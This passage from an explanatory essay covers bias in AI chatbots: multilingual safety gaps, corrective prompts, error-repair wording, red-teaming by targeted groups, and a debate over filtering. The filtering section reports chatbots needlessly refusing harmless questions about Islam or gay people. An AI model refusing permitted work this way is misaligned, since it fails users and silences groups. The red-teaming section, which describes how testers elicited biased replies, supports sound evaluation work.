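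Still, the examples show that a safeguard that works in English may not work in another language, and Xu and Hu found something similar for mental illness in Chinese. ADL suggests that English has far more text explaining why particular phrases are antisemitic, and that Persian-speaking raters may overlook a term they hear every day. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) calls on companies to audit their models' safety in every language they support. In English, too, an earlier ADL project with more than 25,000 chats found gaps in how all six models it tested responded to antisemitic and extremist content, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*.

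### Better instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to avoid. In the study of addiction language, adjusted prompts cut the share of answers with stigmatising terms from 35.4% to 6.3%. Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% lower likelihood, but that figure matches the fall in the odds, while the share fell by 82%. The improvement is large on either measure, and the researchers saw it in all 14 models.

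Instructions probably work so well here because the task is simple. A model can replace "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder" without changing anything else in the answer. Prejudiced judgements are harder to remove, and instructions had much less consistent effects in the vignette tests on mental illness.

Someone also has to write the instruction. A hospital can build one into its software, but a person asking a chatbot about their own drinking probably won't know to write one. The researchers therefore also advise clinicians to proofread a model's text before using it with patients.

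AI companies add standing instructions to their own chatbots, but other businesses that build products on the same models may not use them. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it uses on its own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An operator can add bad instructions just as easily, as xAI did with Grok.

### What an assistant can say after a mistake

No system will stop making errors, so some researchers have asked how to make errors less hurtful. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) bases its proposals on interviews with 16 frustrated users of voice assistants, most of whom spoke several languages.

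Wenzel and Kaufman propose three kinds of repair. *Blame redirection* makes clear that the system, not the user's speech, is at fault. *Identity affirmation* occasionally reminds users of something positive about themselves or their background. *Cultural sensitivity* means, for instance, getting the names of important people in the user's culture right.

Suppose an assistant fails to recognise the name of an Indian singer. "I didn't understand that" leaves open whether the user mispronounced it. "Sorry, I'm still bad at Indian names" puts the blame on the assistant and has the advantage of being true. (Both replies are invented.)

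Affirmation is riskier. The psychological research behind it suggests that it works best when it is subtle and draws on people's strengths, without treating them as vulnerable. An assistant that misheard a user and then praised their English would commit a classic microaggression. To affirm a user's identity, an assistant would also need to know it or guess it from their voice.

In earlier experiments, people thought better of an assistant that corrected its own mistake, and saw an assistant as more intelligent and likeable when it accepted blame and apologised sincerely. But those studies did not focus on the people whom assistants serve worst, and a higher opinion of the assistant doesn't necessarily mean less self-blame. Some of the theory comes from research on stereotype threat, parts of which have not replicated well. Wenzel and Kaufman call their designs preliminary. A fair test would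 repeat the earlier experiment on misheard requests with and without the new replies, and measure self-esteem.

A change that helps one group may also annoy another. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which non-native English speakers liked an assistant that waited longer before replying, while native speakers found the pauses disruptive. Repair, such as an apology, also works only if the system detects its mistake. A failed request is often obvious, but when a chatbot gives a stereotyped answer in a friendly tone, there is no failed request to detect.

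### Testing by the people targeted

Testers who have lived with a stereotype may notice things that a company's own staff overlook. In the Korean study, the 20 participants made 82 attempts to get biased replies about graduates of regional universities and judged 52 successful. They also classified the chatbot's behaviour, counting 139 harmful instances and 41 safe ones. In 17 cases, the chatbot added a prejudice that the tester had not mentioned.

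The participants also criticized the safe replies for repeating the same few arguments, a problem that a test counting only offensive replies would not detect. One called the repetition hypocritical and said that a chatbot that can discriminate in many ways should be able to explain in many ways why not to.

Kim and colleagues did not have outsiders do the same task, so the study can't show that targeted people find more problems than outsiders do. Their best support is earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That greater sensitivity is useful, but it doesn't prove that targeted people would find problems nobody else could.

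The work distressed many testers, and the researchers had planned for this with a counselling psychologist. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content. A questionnaire screened out people with signs of trauma, who received information about counselling. Before the session, the researchers explained the risks aloud and asked participants to reconfirm their consent. They also gave a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and the task.

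The task lasted 45 minutes. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38, and one stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Participants then rested for at least five minutes with a guided breathing video. In a closing discussion, they were told that discomfort was a normal reaction, and they could ask for free counselling during the following week.

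Nobody knows which of these safeguards helped, because every participant had all of them. They would be expensive for a company that employs hundreds of testers. Kim and colleagues recommend longer follow-up care and pay that reflects the emotional effort. They also suggest counting good replies as achievements, so that testers don't succeed only when a chatbot demeans them. This would also give developers examples of good replies.

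### Do filters silence the people they protect?

Critics of filtering can cite much of the evidence above. Detoxified models got worse at text about gay people and Muslims, guardrails blocked questions that chatbots would have answered fairly, and the word list used to filter C4 removed harmless pages about same-sex couples. Xu and colleagues mention that Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam, from which a Muslim user might reasonably have concluded that the company considered their religion indecent.

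One study argues that having one's identity silenced in this way can lead to self-stigma and long-term damage to health, but this is a hypothesis because the study measured models, not users. It is clearer that refusals hinder legitimate work, since a historian, novelist or teacher may need a chatbot to discuss hateful language.

Defenders of filtering reply that crude filters caused most of this damage. Welbl and colleagues say that less biased classifiers may avoid the trade-off. Results from recent models partly support this view. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra both handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, which suggests that greater safety does not always require more refusals. Anthropic's results are more mixed. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude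 models.

An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for some groups. Needless refusals could fall from 5% to 2% of all questions, for example, and still be 10% for questions about being gay. Companies could answer the objection much more convincingly by publishing refusal rates for each group and dialect.

Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect classifier. Welbl and colleagues think that a model should generally not use slurs that a group has reclaimed, because a model doesn't belong to any group, but they accept that some applications may need an exception. A gay playwright who wants realistic dialogue is an obvious case. But the chatbot can't verify that the user is a gay playwright, and someone who wants to write abuse could make the same claim.

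### Discrimination outside the chatbot

A chatbot could pass all of these tests without changing the conditions that make its users unhappy. A gay teenager may get a kind and careful answer and still live with parents who reject him. Minority stress comes mainly from families, employers, landlords and institutions, which better software doesn't reform. A clinic might also treat a chatbot that passes the tests as a cheap replacement for staff, or a company might find it easier to apologise gracefully for misunderstanding people than to collect the speech data that would help it understand them.

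This is a strong argument against relying on technical fixes alone, but it gives little reason to avoid them. Nobody has shown that work on fairer chatbots takes money or attention away from other efforts against discrimination. When people use a model to make decisions, its biased output also contributes to the discrimination. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed biased recommendations so closely that correcting them would have changed who got an interview.

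The applicant with bipolar disorder needs more than a chatbot that writes politely about her. Even if the landlord's chatbot stops suggesting a larger deposit, he may think of it himself, and she would then depend on housing law and its enforcement. A chatbot could also help her by telling her that the landlord's demands may be illegal and where she can complain.
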